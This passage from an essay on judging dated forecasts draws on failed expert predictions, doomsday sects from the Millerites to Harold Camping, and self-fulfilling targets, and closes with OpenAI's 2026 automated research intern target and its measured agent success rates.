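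Cotra's trend in computing costs was real, but she relied on judgement to get from cheap computing to transformative AI. Luu objects that Cotra was not an expert on computer chips, and that her estimate of the chance of transformative AI this century could be anything from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. A commenter replied that physics and ordinary extrapolation limit the range of plausible price falls, and that assuming a different fall would have much less effect on the chances for the next ten or twenty years.

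### Experts who expected an event too late

A sceptic who says that an event is far off is also making a prediction, and some predictions of this kind have famously failed. Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France in 1908 that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903, and Wright said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He was one of the best-informed people in the world on the subject, but he was recalling a private remark made after a discouraging season of glider tests, not a considered forecast that he had published.

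On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine", as *The Times* reported the next day. He was discussing experiments in which physicists bombarded atoms with particles, and he was right that these used more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, by his own later account, read about the speech and then thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons. He didn't yet know of an element that would sustain one, and nobody discovered nuclear fission until the end of 1938. People often tell a more dramatic version, such as the AI researcher Stuart Russell's, in which Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Szilard thought of one. Rutherford's actual mistake was to treat the limits of the methods he knew as limits on what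 anyone could do.

Both stories show that an expert can badly overestimate how far off an event is, even when it is close. They are no better than the story about coffee as evidence of how often this happens, because people who tell them have picked them for their endings. Luu adds a more recent example, in which Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was no chance that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market. By contrast, physicists who called perpetual motion impossible have been right for centuries. To know which error is more common, someone would have to take a large set of dated predictions and count how many events came earlier than predicted and how many came later. If the lesson from Asimov's predictions holds more widely, far more would have come late than early.

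### What the argument does establish

The record gives a listener good reason to discount the popularity of a doomsday prediction. If Landau-Taylor is right that the public has feared some technological apocalypse for most of the time since 1918, then the chance of finding such a fear today was perhaps 95% whether or not a disaster was near, so its existence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same applies to a vivid scenario that shows only how a disaster could happen. Palladium's essay argues that intellectuals tend to make a sound case that some catastrophe is possible and then a much weaker one that it will come soon. A listener should ask for evidence that it will come soon.

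A reader should also distrust high confidence in any long-range technology forecast. If Kahn and Wiener were about 90% sure of their forecasts but right 45% of the time, a similar forecaster who is sure of a date today should be given closer to even odds of being right, and perhaps lower odds if he predicts something much less ordinary than they did.

But, as with the failed predictions of Castro's death, if she discounts a prediction, she only goes back to her earlier estimate. A hundred failed prophecies about other things are no reason to go below it, unless she relied on prophets to reach it. Landau-Taylor accepts something close to this. He thinks technology's power to destroy keeps growing and the world must be closer to a technological catastrophe than it was in 1918, but that this doesn't show whether to expect one in five years, fifty or five hundred. He recommends judging each prediction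 on its technical merits.

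## Religious groups whose predicted dates passed

Every date set for the end of the world has so far passed without it. Religious groups are still useful for studying deferral, because some have seen many of their dates pass and their members had jobs, savings and friendships at stake. But researchers are rarely present when a date passes. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When The Bombs Drop*, were present because they had joined a Montana sect about a month before it expected a nuclear war. Afterwards, some members who had presented themselves as true believers insisted that they had always been sceptical. An interviewer who arrived later would probably have believed them, and most studies rely on late interviews or old documents. Researchers have rarely measured belief before the date, though economists did so with followers of the radio preacher Harold Camping in 2011. Historians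 can follow a movement for much longer, but only if it left written records.

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer in New York State, took his date from a verse in the biblical book of Daniel which says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He reasoned as follows:

1. The cleansing of the sanctuary means the purification of the earth at Christ's return.
2. A day in prophecy stands for a year, so the wait is 2,300 years.
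3. The count begins in 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree that allowed the Jews to restore Jerusalem.
4. 2,300 − 457 = 1843.

Miller had worked this out by 1818 and began preaching it in 1831. He later specified the year from March 1843 to March 1844. When that year ended, his followers could point to a real mistake in the arithmetic, because there is no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, so 2,300 full years from 457 BC end in 1844. In the summer of 1844 the preacher Samuel Snow narrowed the date to October 22. By the calendar he used, that was the Jewish Day of Atonement, when the high priest used to cleanse the sanctuary in the ancient Temple. Miller accepted the new date only about two weeks before it arrived.

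Accounting for the missing year zero corrected the arithmetic but did not make the date better evidence, because no step in the calculation depended on anything happening in the 1840s. Unless the verse did contain the date, Miller would have reached the same year even if Christ's return had been due in 2500. His prediction also shows the limits of checking whether a forecaster's predicted wait shrinks. Miller's fell from about 25 years in 1818 to about 12 in 1831, as it should, but only because he had chosen a year and kept to it.

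*Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) gives an estimate of 50,000 members for Miller's movement. In May 1844, after the year he had originally predicted had ended, Miller wrote, "I confess my error, and acknowledge my disappointment", though he still expected Christ to return soon. Most of his followers still expected it after October 22 had passed. Some worked out new dates, including one in 1854, but fewer people accepted each new date. Others decided that the chronology had been slightly wrong and that Christ would come soon, on a day nobody could know.

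Hiram Edson, an Adventist leader in Port Gibson, New York, kept the date but changed the event it marked. The morning after his group had waited in his barn for Christ's return, he set out to comfort other disappointed believers. On the way he concluded that on October 22 Christ had instead entered the innermost room of the heavenly sanctuary for the first time, and had work to do there before coming to earth. The believers who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists.

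### Four responses to a missed date

| Response | Millerites who chose it | What could still prove the belief wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning the belief | Those who left the movement | Nothing is left to disprove |
| Recalculating | Those who expected Christ in 1854 | The new date passing |
| Saying that the event happened invisibly | Edson and the Seventh-day Adventists | No observation anyone could make |
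| Giving up dates | Those who expected Christ soon, on an unknown day | At most, a very long wait |

The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt proposed a slightly different list in 1972, which included groups that blame members or outsiders for interfering with the timetable. Melton thinks that recalculating the date is usually a temporary solution, and that the lasting one is to reinterpret the predicted visible event as an invisible one.

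A group can respond to a failed prediction in several ways in turn. In 1814 the English prophet Joanna Southcott, aged 64, announced that she would bear a holy child called Shiloh, and several doctors said she was pregnant. No child appeared, and she died soon after her symptoms ended. A follower named George Turner made the untestable claim that Shiloh had gone to heaven directly from the womb, but then made a testable prediction that the child would return in 1820. When Shiloh did not appear, Turner lost credibility and followers turned to John Wroe, who said the return would follow a period of testing of no fixed length.

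Giving up dates can be a reasonable response. When October 22 passed without Christ's return, that refuted the calculation behind the date, but it was hardly surprising to someone who believed only that he would return one day. She could go back to whatever confidence she had before she heard of Miller, but her belief would no longer give her any reason to expect the event in one decade more than in another.

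Scholars disagree about whether Christianity began with a missed date. In the Gospels, Jesus tells his listeners that some of them will live to see the kingdom of God. In 1906 Albert Schweitzer argued that Jesus expected the end of the world within that generation, and that his followers had to rework their beliefs when it did not come. C. H. Dodd replied in the 1930s that Jesus meant a kingdom that had already arrived with his own ministry. If Dodd is right, there was no future date to miss, though a sceptic may suspect that his reading is a late case of invisible fulfilment. One New Testament letter answers people who mock the delay by saying that to God a day is like a thousand years, a measure by which no wait could count as late.

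### Movements that missed many dates

The Jehovah's Witnesses have outlasted several predicted dates. Conway Hall, a London ethical society, lists 1874, 1914, 1925, 1941 and 1975. The Witnesses now teach that Christ began to rule invisibly in heaven in 1914, a kind of reinterpretation also found among the Millerites. Before 1975, their publications said that 6,000 years of human history would end in autumn of that year, and many members expected Armageddon to follow. In 1920 their leader Joseph Rutherford had coined the slogan "Millions now living will never die!" It named no year, but it implied that the end would come within the lifetimes of people then alive, the youngest of whom were about 105 by 2026.

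Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects to treating the history of Jehovah's Witnesses as a string of failed forecasts. He accepts that some of their speculation failed, but argues that the dates changed mainly because the group revised its biblical chronology. He says the Witnesses use prophecy more to discern God's plan in history than to predict the future. That may well be how members see it, but a group whose date has just passed has an unusually strong reason to recheck its chronology, so a revision can be both scholarly and a response to the failed date. If the dates were never meant as predictions, outsiders have even less reason to use them as evidence about timing.

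The most detailed record of a group repeatedly postponing its date comes from a breakaway Baha'i sect in Montana. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. He had written that any religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. When the war did not begin, he moved the date to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, by which time apparently nobody believed him. He later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws".

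In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty dates that Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had set by 1995. They sorted the leaders' explanations for failed predictions into seven kinds, including claims that a prediction had been fulfilled spiritually, that some other physical event had fulfilled it, or that it had been a test of faith. Jensen also pointed out that, in Baha'i teaching, Noah had predicted the flood several times before it came.

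Chase's closest prediction was that a nuclear bomb would destroy New York on November 29, 1992. Three months later, terrorists set off a conventional bomb at the World Trade Center. Chase cited a verse in Daniel about "a season and a time", took a season to be three months and declared that he had been right. In 1994, after several more misses, he claimed that the group had "a 100 percent track record". But he set eighteen dates between 1990 and 1995. If any disaster in the three months after a date counted as a success, those dates could cover up to 54 of the 72 months, so he was likely to have an apparent success even without any foreknowledge.

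Ordinary members changed more than their leaders. In 1980 they built and stocked fallout shelters. By 1986, when Jensen said that Halley's comet would strike the earth, they had dismantled the shelters, and they made hardly any preparations. They also began offering excuses before a date instead of after it, saying that it might only be a test or that Jensen was only a man. One former official said that people mostly didn't believe the predictions and would be shocked if one came true. In 1996 Balch and colleagues found only one member who still gave the dates much weight, and he said he would leave if there was no nuclear war by 2000.

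The other members had, in effect, learned to treat Jensen's and Chase's dates as no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1) while staying loyal to Jensen. Most members had stopped believing in the dates and stayed for the rest of the religion, so the group's survival through twenty missed dates doesn't show that their belief in the dates was unshakable.

### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

The best-known study of a missed date is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, said that beings from space had warned her of a flood that would devastate North America on December 21, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers before it came. The three psychologists joined the group undercover, along with several paid observers.

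The three psychologists had expected that committed believers who had one another's support would respond to a failed prediction by believing more strongly and trying harder to convert others. The failure would clash with everything the believers had given up for the prediction, causing a discomfort that Festinger called cognitive dissonance. Winning converts would relieve it, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The book reported that the group had made little effort to recruit before the date and had turned reporters away. After Martin received a message in the early hours of December 21 that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, they began telephoning the press. The psychologists suggested that the same process might explain why the first Christians spread their faith after the crucifixion, and several New Testament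 scholars took up the idea.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent researcher, compared *When Prophecy Fails* with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and UFO magazines of the 1950s, and found that the group had been recruiting for months before the date. In April 1954 Martin was already writing down messages from space that told her to spread the news. In August her follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, sent out an announcement of the flood. According to the book, apparently none of the more than fifty recipients published it, but one magazine printed it in September and a sequel in October. On December 18, Riecken himself noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

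*When Prophecy Fails* also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin and another member spent more than an hour explaining the prediction to a man selling cemetery plots. On December 18, when the saucers had already failed to arrive once, Martin lectured a visiting air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book presented the salesman's visit as part of a period when the group recruited little, and the sergeant's as an example of its new effort to win converts.

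After the date, the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she told a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm. She went on to lead another group under the name Sister Thedra, and her later followers compiled her teachings in 24 books. Kelly reports that the books contain no defense of the flood prediction or the message that had cancelled it.

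The researchers had also influenced the group they were studying. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, and Martin told him he was a favourite son of God. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken criticized Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken said that his faith was weak and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up everything and could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as support for Festinger's theory. Riecken went back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message saying that God had called off the flood.

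Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, invented a dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood, and later pretended to receive messages from space. Williams and a second observer had come to the group to study Martin's prediction, so their stories could not independently confirm it. Martin believed they did, and was impressed by how mysteriously the two had arrived.

This interference makes the book's main evidence that conviction increased almost worthless, because nobody can know what Martin and Laughead would have said without Riecken. It also strengthens the case that belief collapsed. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their paid observers made up a third of the group. If belief in the flood died out even with so many people pretending to share it, it would probably have died out at least as fast without them.

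Kelly goes further and says that the authors knew their central claims were false. The field notes support this most strongly for the claims about recruitment, because they record recruiting that the book left out or played down. They are weaker evidence about the authors' other beliefs, since researchers can interfere with a group and still sincerely think that the group proves their theory.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting. He thinks Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the flood failed to come, and that flaws in the study undermine the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. Some of Kelly's evidence of recantation is also ambiguous. Laughead said in 1955 that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like Edson's claim that the event had happened out of sight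 than an admission of a mistake.

In response to the first objection, Kelly's paper argues that Festinger and his co-authors expected the Millerites to give up only Miller's prediction, not Christianity. By the same standard, Martin's continued belief in space beings doesn't count as belief that survived the evidence. Both men can be right about what happened, since Martin gave up her date but kept a belief that had no date attached.

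### Attempts to repeat the finding

In 1962, Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first test of Festinger's theory on another group. They studied a Pentecostal group they called the Church of the True Word. Its leader's prophecies seemed to foretell an imminent nuclear attack. About 135 members went into fallout shelters, and 103 stayed there for 42 days. Hardyck and Braden were not in the shelters and relied on what members said after coming out.

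Members said that the experience had strengthened their faith. They reread the recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They concluded that God had been testing them and using them to warn a sleeping world. They still believed that war was near, but made no effort to win converts, although reporters gave them plenty of opportunities. Kelly cites the study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruitment. But Balch and colleagues and Melton both describe a group whose faith held firm, so the case contradicts only Festinger's prediction about recruiting.

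What happened after the 1980 date in Montana contradicted both parts of the prediction. About 80 people had attended a dinner in Missoula the night before the date. Only 36 believers came to the next gathering, on May 16, and by late September attendance had fallen to 11. Jensen urged his followers to teach as never before and brought a box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took any. Six months after the date, only four members in Missoula had left the faith, but almost all the members in other states had given up on Jensen. Kelly adds that studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses by Zygmunt in 1970 and Richard Singelenberg in 1989 also found that missed dates hurt recruitment.

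Hardyck and Braden suggested that the Pentecostals didn't need converts because outsiders had ridiculed them less than Martin's group and because they were close enough to reassure one another. Balch and colleagues added that Jensen's followers were in separate shelters across four states and heard his explanations by word of mouth, while members of the other two groups had waited together, or at least in contact with one another, and heard their leader's explanation quickly. These ideas are plausible, but the researchers devised them after seeing the results, and with only three groups, almost any difference between them could seem to be the cause. The researchers were also trying to explain why Martin's group began recruiting after its date, and if Kelly is right that it had been recruiting all along, much of that change didn't happen.

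### Why the survivors are easier to find

Many scholars of religion doubted that believers recruit harder after a predicted date passes, but still accepted that the groups usually survive. Dawson (1999) listed studies of missed dates and recorded whether each group had survived. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that most such lists suffer from survivorship bias, because a group that dissolved is harder to study than one that still exists. He says that even in the published cases, the most common outcome was that the group ended. Kelly reports that of five groups Melton had treated as survivors, two fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and the fate of another can't be checked.

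Part of this disagreement is about what survival means. Dawson's entry for Martin's group is "Yes, for a time", while Kelly would count the same group as dead within weeks. The Millerites are also hard to classify. Festinger and his co-authors wrote that the movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845, and Melton replied that it still had several million members. Most of those members were born long after 1844, so the membership figure is little evidence of how many of the people who had waited for Christ that October kept their faith.

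The bias that Kelly describes could be large. Suppose 100 groups miss a date, 80 break up within a year and 20 survive. Decades later, a historian can trace 18 of the survivors but only 8 of the groups that broke up. She would conclude that 69% of groups survive a missed date, when the true figure is 20%. The distortion is worse for groups with many missed dates. If four in five groups break up after each miss and every survivor sets a new date, only 8 out of 1,000 will miss a fourth date. Those eight could easily become the famous cases and give the impression that believers rarely learn from a missed date.

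A group can also disappear because it believed its own prediction. The Catholic Apostolic Church expected Christ to return between 1838 and 1855. According to Conway Hall, it made no arrangements for appointing new clergy after that, so it eventually died out.

Kelly also argues that groups survive a failed prediction better if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on one person's revelations. This fits the Millerites, who could blame Miller's interpretation and still trust the Bible, whereas Martin's followers relied mainly on her word. Kelly's argument also implies that a group's survival depends on what else its members believe, and is no evidence that its date was nearly right.

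Groups that keep setting new dates also inflate any list of failed prophecies. After 100 failures, Laplace's rule gives the next prophecy a 1% chance, but this assumes that the failures are independent. If ten groups had made ten predictions each, and each group's dates all came from one mistaken method, the list would contain only ten independent failures, and the rule would give about 8%. That is far too high for the next prophet's prediction, but anyone using the list as evidence against a different kind of prediction should count Jensen's and Chase's twenty dates as closer to one failure than to twenty.

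## Conviction, targets and motivation

A person can sincerely believe in a date, be almost certain of it and have no good evidence for it. Sincerity is whether she believes what she says, confidence is how probable she thinks it is, and support is how strongly her evidence bears on it. Conviction, or how firmly someone holds an expectation, impresses listeners because they assume that nobody becomes so sure without a good reason. Economists who studied Harold Camping's followers in 2011 found about as much conviction about his predicted date as they could measure, but the date passed uneventfully.

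### The price of a cheque after Judgment Day

Camping ran Family Radio, a network of 164 American stations and relays. He predicted that on May 21, 2011, God would take the saved to heaven and leave everyone else to five months of horror, then destroy the world on October 21. Using a method much like William Miller's, he dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC, read God's warning of rain in seven days as a prediction about the end of the world, and counted each day as a thousand years. In a 1992 book he had suggested September 1994 without claiming to be certain, but he said there was "no longer any question" about the 2011 date.

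For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays shortly before the date. They offered Family Radio members a choice between a $5 cheque that day and a cheque payable in four weeks. Each participant looked at 50 amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every one she would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. Coin tosses decided whether her choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the 50 amounts at random. She got that amount in four weeks if she had circled it, and $5 that day if she hadn't. Her answers could not affect the draw, so she had nothing to gain by misstating her preferences.

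The comparison group was 29 Seventh-day Adventists in San Francisco, who also expect Christ's return but hold that nobody can know the date. Half of the Adventists would wait four weeks for $7 or less. Of the 23 Family Radio members, one would wait for $200, and the other 22 would not wait for anything under $500. If $7 reflects ordinary impatience, someone who is 50% sure that money will soon be worthless should ask for $14, and someone who is 90% sure should ask for $70. Asking for $500 implies being at least 98.6% sure.

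The sample was small, and about half the people who read the consent form declined to take part. The stakes were modest. A participant who circled everything above $5 could expect $79 if her choice counted, but the chance of that was 50% for some participants and 6% for others. A believer who refused to wait gave up about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. Someone might give up $5 out of loyalty to Camping, but the members with more to lose refused just as firmly. They also chose in private, so they had little reason to pretend.

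Augenblick and colleagues also model faith on Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because a believer loses little if he doesn't exist and gains enormously if he does. In their model, some people choose to believe fully because they expect a reward for it, and fewer do so when belief becomes more expensive. Augenblick and colleagues say that the results support such a "demand for beliefs" and rule out beliefs based on evidence. That seems too strong. The members' choices did not respond to the price, but one would also expect this if they simply found Camping's arithmetic convincing. The experiment is good evidence of how sure the members were but much weaker evidence of why they were sure.

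The certainty of Camping's followers was not evidence about the date. It came from his calculation, which, like Miller's, would have produced the same year whatever was going to happen in it. Within hours of the day passing, some of them were proposing new times and dates, as members of other groups had done before them.

### Whether a motive cancels the evidence

A firm expectation can make people work harder, give money and stay together. It is no evidence about timing if people's motives would have made them equally sure whether or not the event was near, as was the case with Camping's followers. Some sceptics conclude that a firm expectation can only motivate people, because hope, fear or loyalty can explain it whether or not it is true. But they usually show only that a motive exists, which is a much weaker claim than that the motive would have made people equally sure either way.

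Suppose that 60% of the researchers who judge by the evidence become convinced that an event is near if it is, and 20% do if it isn't. Others become convinced whatever the evidence, because they want it to be true. A listener who can't tell the two kinds apart hears a randomly chosen researcher express a firm conviction that the event is near.

| Researchers convinced by motive alone | Chance of conviction if the event is near | If it is not near | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate, starting from 20% |
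|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Half | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 90% | 96% | 92% | 1.04 | 21% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |

A rival explanation can therefore make the researchers' conviction much weaker evidence without accounting for most of them. When motive alone convinces half of the researchers, the listener's estimate rises by 5 points instead of 23. But their conviction stops being evidence only if the rival explanation accounts for everyone, or if the researchers who do look at the evidence read it no better than chance.

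A forecaster's confidence is informative if it has been higher when he was right. Suppose two forecasters made predictions about 100 events, 50 of which happened. One was certain of 45 events that happened and 45 that didn't, so his certainty has a likelihood ratio of 1. The other was certain of 30 that happened and 10 that didn't, which gives a ratio of 3. She is overconfident, because a quarter of her certainties were wrong, but her certainty is still evidence that an event will happen. Camping was unsure about 1994 and sure about 2011, and the event he predicted didn't happen on any of the dates he gave in either year.

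Proof of sincerity can help a listener who suspects a forecaster of lying. Several of Camping's followers told the researchers that they were making financial decisions based on the date, and few people do that for a claim they don't believe. Once the listener is satisfied that a forecaster is honest, she should give his prediction the same weight as that of any honest person with the same information and habits, which in Camping's case was no weight at all.

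### Believing a date and planning on it

In 1877 the mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship but talks himself into trusting it. He sends it out full of emigrants, sincerely wishing them well, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford held that the evidence gave the man no right to his belief, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. By the same standard, a forecaster whose date turns out to be right may still have had no good reason to name it.

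William James argued in 1896 that people may sometimes let their hopes decide what they believe. He restricted this to choices between beliefs that are live, forced and momentous, and that the evidence cannot settle. Philosophers now distinguish evidential reasons, which bear on whether a belief is true, from practical reasons, which bear on whether it would be good to have it. Pascal's wager offers a practical reason to believe in God. Similarly, a team might have a practical reason to believe that human-level AI is two years away if the belief would make it work harder. That may be a good reason for the team, but it gives an outsider no reason to expect AI in two years. Dates also fit James's conditions poorly, because nobody is forced to accept or reject a date such as 2028. A person can give it a probability of 30% and act on that.

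Acting on a possibility doesn't require believing in it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition for some purposes and not for others. He distinguishes this acceptance from both belief and pretence. For example, the head of a safety research group might think that human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. She could still make 2030 the group's deadline, because work finished later might be useless in the cases she worries about most. She would use the 20% estimate when deciding whether to take out a thirty-year mortgage. Bratman (1999), in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, explains that people with limited time and a need to coordinate rely on plans to narrow the options they consider. A shared deadline narrows the options for a group. But if a member of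 the group tells a reporter that "we expect it by 2030", the reporter may mistake the deadline for a forecast.

Rabbinic Judaism taught people to expect the Messiah without dating his arrival. In a passage of the Babylonian Talmud, a rabbi curses those who calculate the end, because people who see the calculated time pass will say that the Messiah is never coming. The passage says to wait for him even if he is late. The twelfth of Maimonides' thirteen principles of faith, written in the twelfth century, likewise requires belief that the Messiah will come and forbids setting a time. The rabbis did not always follow this rule. The same part of the Talmud records several calculations, and Maimonides himself passed on a family tradition about when prophecy would return.

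The Talmud's objection is mainly about what a missed date does to faith, but it also makes sense as advice about evidence. Someone who has tied her belief to a date will probably read too much into its passing. An expectation without a date, like that of the Millerites who gave up dates, gives no information about timing. It need not disrupt ordinary life, either. According to a saying attributed to the first-century rabbi Yohanan ben Zakkai, anyone holding a sapling when the Messiah arrives should plant it before going out to greet him. The Adventists in the Camping experiment on average put the chance of Judgment Day coming in their lifetimes at about 40%, and still made the same choices about money as ordinary people in laboratory studies.

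### Targets set by people who can affect the outcome

James also described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap, and who is more likely to make it if he believes he can. Suppose that climbers who believe they can make the leap land safely 80% of the time, and those who doubt it 50% of the time. An onlooker who learns that the climber believes should raise her estimate of his chances, even if he believes because he needs to, since the belief itself makes a safe landing more likely. He would still be overconfident if he thought he could not fall.

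A target works in a similar way if the person who sets it controls enough of what it takes to meet it. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The country's only human spaceflight had lasted about fifteen minutes. But the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had advised the government a few weeks earlier that a crash programme could succeed by 1967 or 1968, and Congress later gave NASA more than 4% of federal spending at the peak. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Someone who followed these events in the early 1960s had good reason to move her own estimate earlier, because the government could afford the attempt and was paying for it, and its engineers thought the date feasible.

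A target announced without funding is much weaker evidence. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush called for an American flag on Mars by 2019, the fiftieth anniversary of the Moon landing. Congress did not fund the plan, and nobody has gone to Mars yet. People remember Kennedy's Moon target far better, so anyone who judges presidential targets by it will trust them too much.

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent roughly $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, but the money was not enough to achieve all its goals. The ten-year project began in 1982 and was meant to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge and converse with people in ordinary language. The researchers built parallel machines that carried out logical inference quickly, which the project's defenders say was its real technical aim. By 1992, however, the machines were nowhere near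 holding a conversation, and cheaper commercial computers had removed much of the advantage of the special hardware.

Apollo, at about $25 billion, was a much larger programme than the Japanese project, but I think the kind of work that remained mattered more. NASA's engineers had to build bigger and more reliable versions of things whose physics they understood, and they could test them stage by stage. Nobody in 1982 knew how to make a computer understand language, and the Japanese project had committed to one approach, programming in formal logic. Suppose well-funded programmes meet 60% of their targets when the remaining work is engineering and 10% when it depends on a discovery. A listener who thinks the two kinds of work are equally likely should put the chance of success at 35%. Her estimate could rise or fall a lot if she learned more about the work, but the director's determination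 should barely affect it.

### Predictions that change their own chances

The sociologist Robert Merton popularized the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a false rumour that a bank is failing leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. Researchers in the sociology of expectations, such as Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, study a similar effect in technology. A promise that a device is coming attracts money and staff. Once enough people have organized their work around the promise, its makers feel obliged to deliver and their rivals to keep up.

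Moore's law is the standard case of a prediction that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed what each new generation of chips would need and when. Equipment makers could invest in the next generation because they expected chipmakers to be ready for it, and chipmakers could rely on the equipment for the same reason. A date in the roadmap was good evidence about timing because the firms that would have to meet it were using it as their schedule.

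But a schedule can't have caused the trend Moore first noticed, because nobody was following one yet, and it could not keep the trend going indefinitely. In 2015 Intel acknowledged that its doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years. Shared expectations can keep an industry on schedule only while firms can find and afford solutions to the engineering problems in time.

A prediction can also prevent what it predicts, as the warnings about computer failures in the year 2000 may have done by prompting repairs. Announcing the right probability can therefore make it wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that some forecast can still be correct after people have heard it, provided that their reaction changes smoothly with the number announced.

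Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and that this chance falls by six percentage points for every ten points of probability the public assigns to it. A forecaster who announces 80% brings the real chance down to 32%. If she announces 32%, people relax and the chance is about 61%. Only an announcement of 50% remains correct after people react to it.

The same arithmetic applies to a technology that needs investors. Suppose it has a 20% chance of arriving by some date if nobody expects it to, and that chance rises five percentage points for every ten points of public confidence. A forecast of 40% will then be well calibrated if everyone believes it. A promoter who persuades everyone that the chance is 90% raises it to 65%, so he has still overstated the odds by 25 points. His accuracy and his influence have to be judged separately, which is easier if he also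 says what he expects to happen if nobody listens to him.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

In October 2025 Sam Altman set two targets for OpenAI: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025) quotes his caveat, "We may totally fail at this goal". Reporters still made the targets sound like forecasts. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the company was "tracking toward" the dates, and a journalist at The Information called them a "very specific prediction". OpenAI has the staff, money and computers to pursue both targets, so they are better evidence about timing than an outsider's enthusiasm. But Altman gave no probability of meeting either one,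 and his caveat is compatible with almost any probability.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had met its first target, a research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and an AI classifier judged which tasks were successful.

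A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Even a month after the deadline, agents working alone failed at nearly two thirds of the longer tasks. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim that it met the target, because its definition allows human direction and doesn't say how often the system must succeed. A stricter grader could have required the system to finish most multi-day tasks, and might have concluded that OpenAI missed the target. OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and took the measurements, so its verdict is weaker evidence than the figures.

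The figures suggest real progress, with some reservations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster.

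Having good ideas may be the part of the job that still depends on a discovery. The researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea behind their work. For its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae also reports that one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for much longer. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern coming up with ideas, which an independent researcher has to do, unlike an intern.

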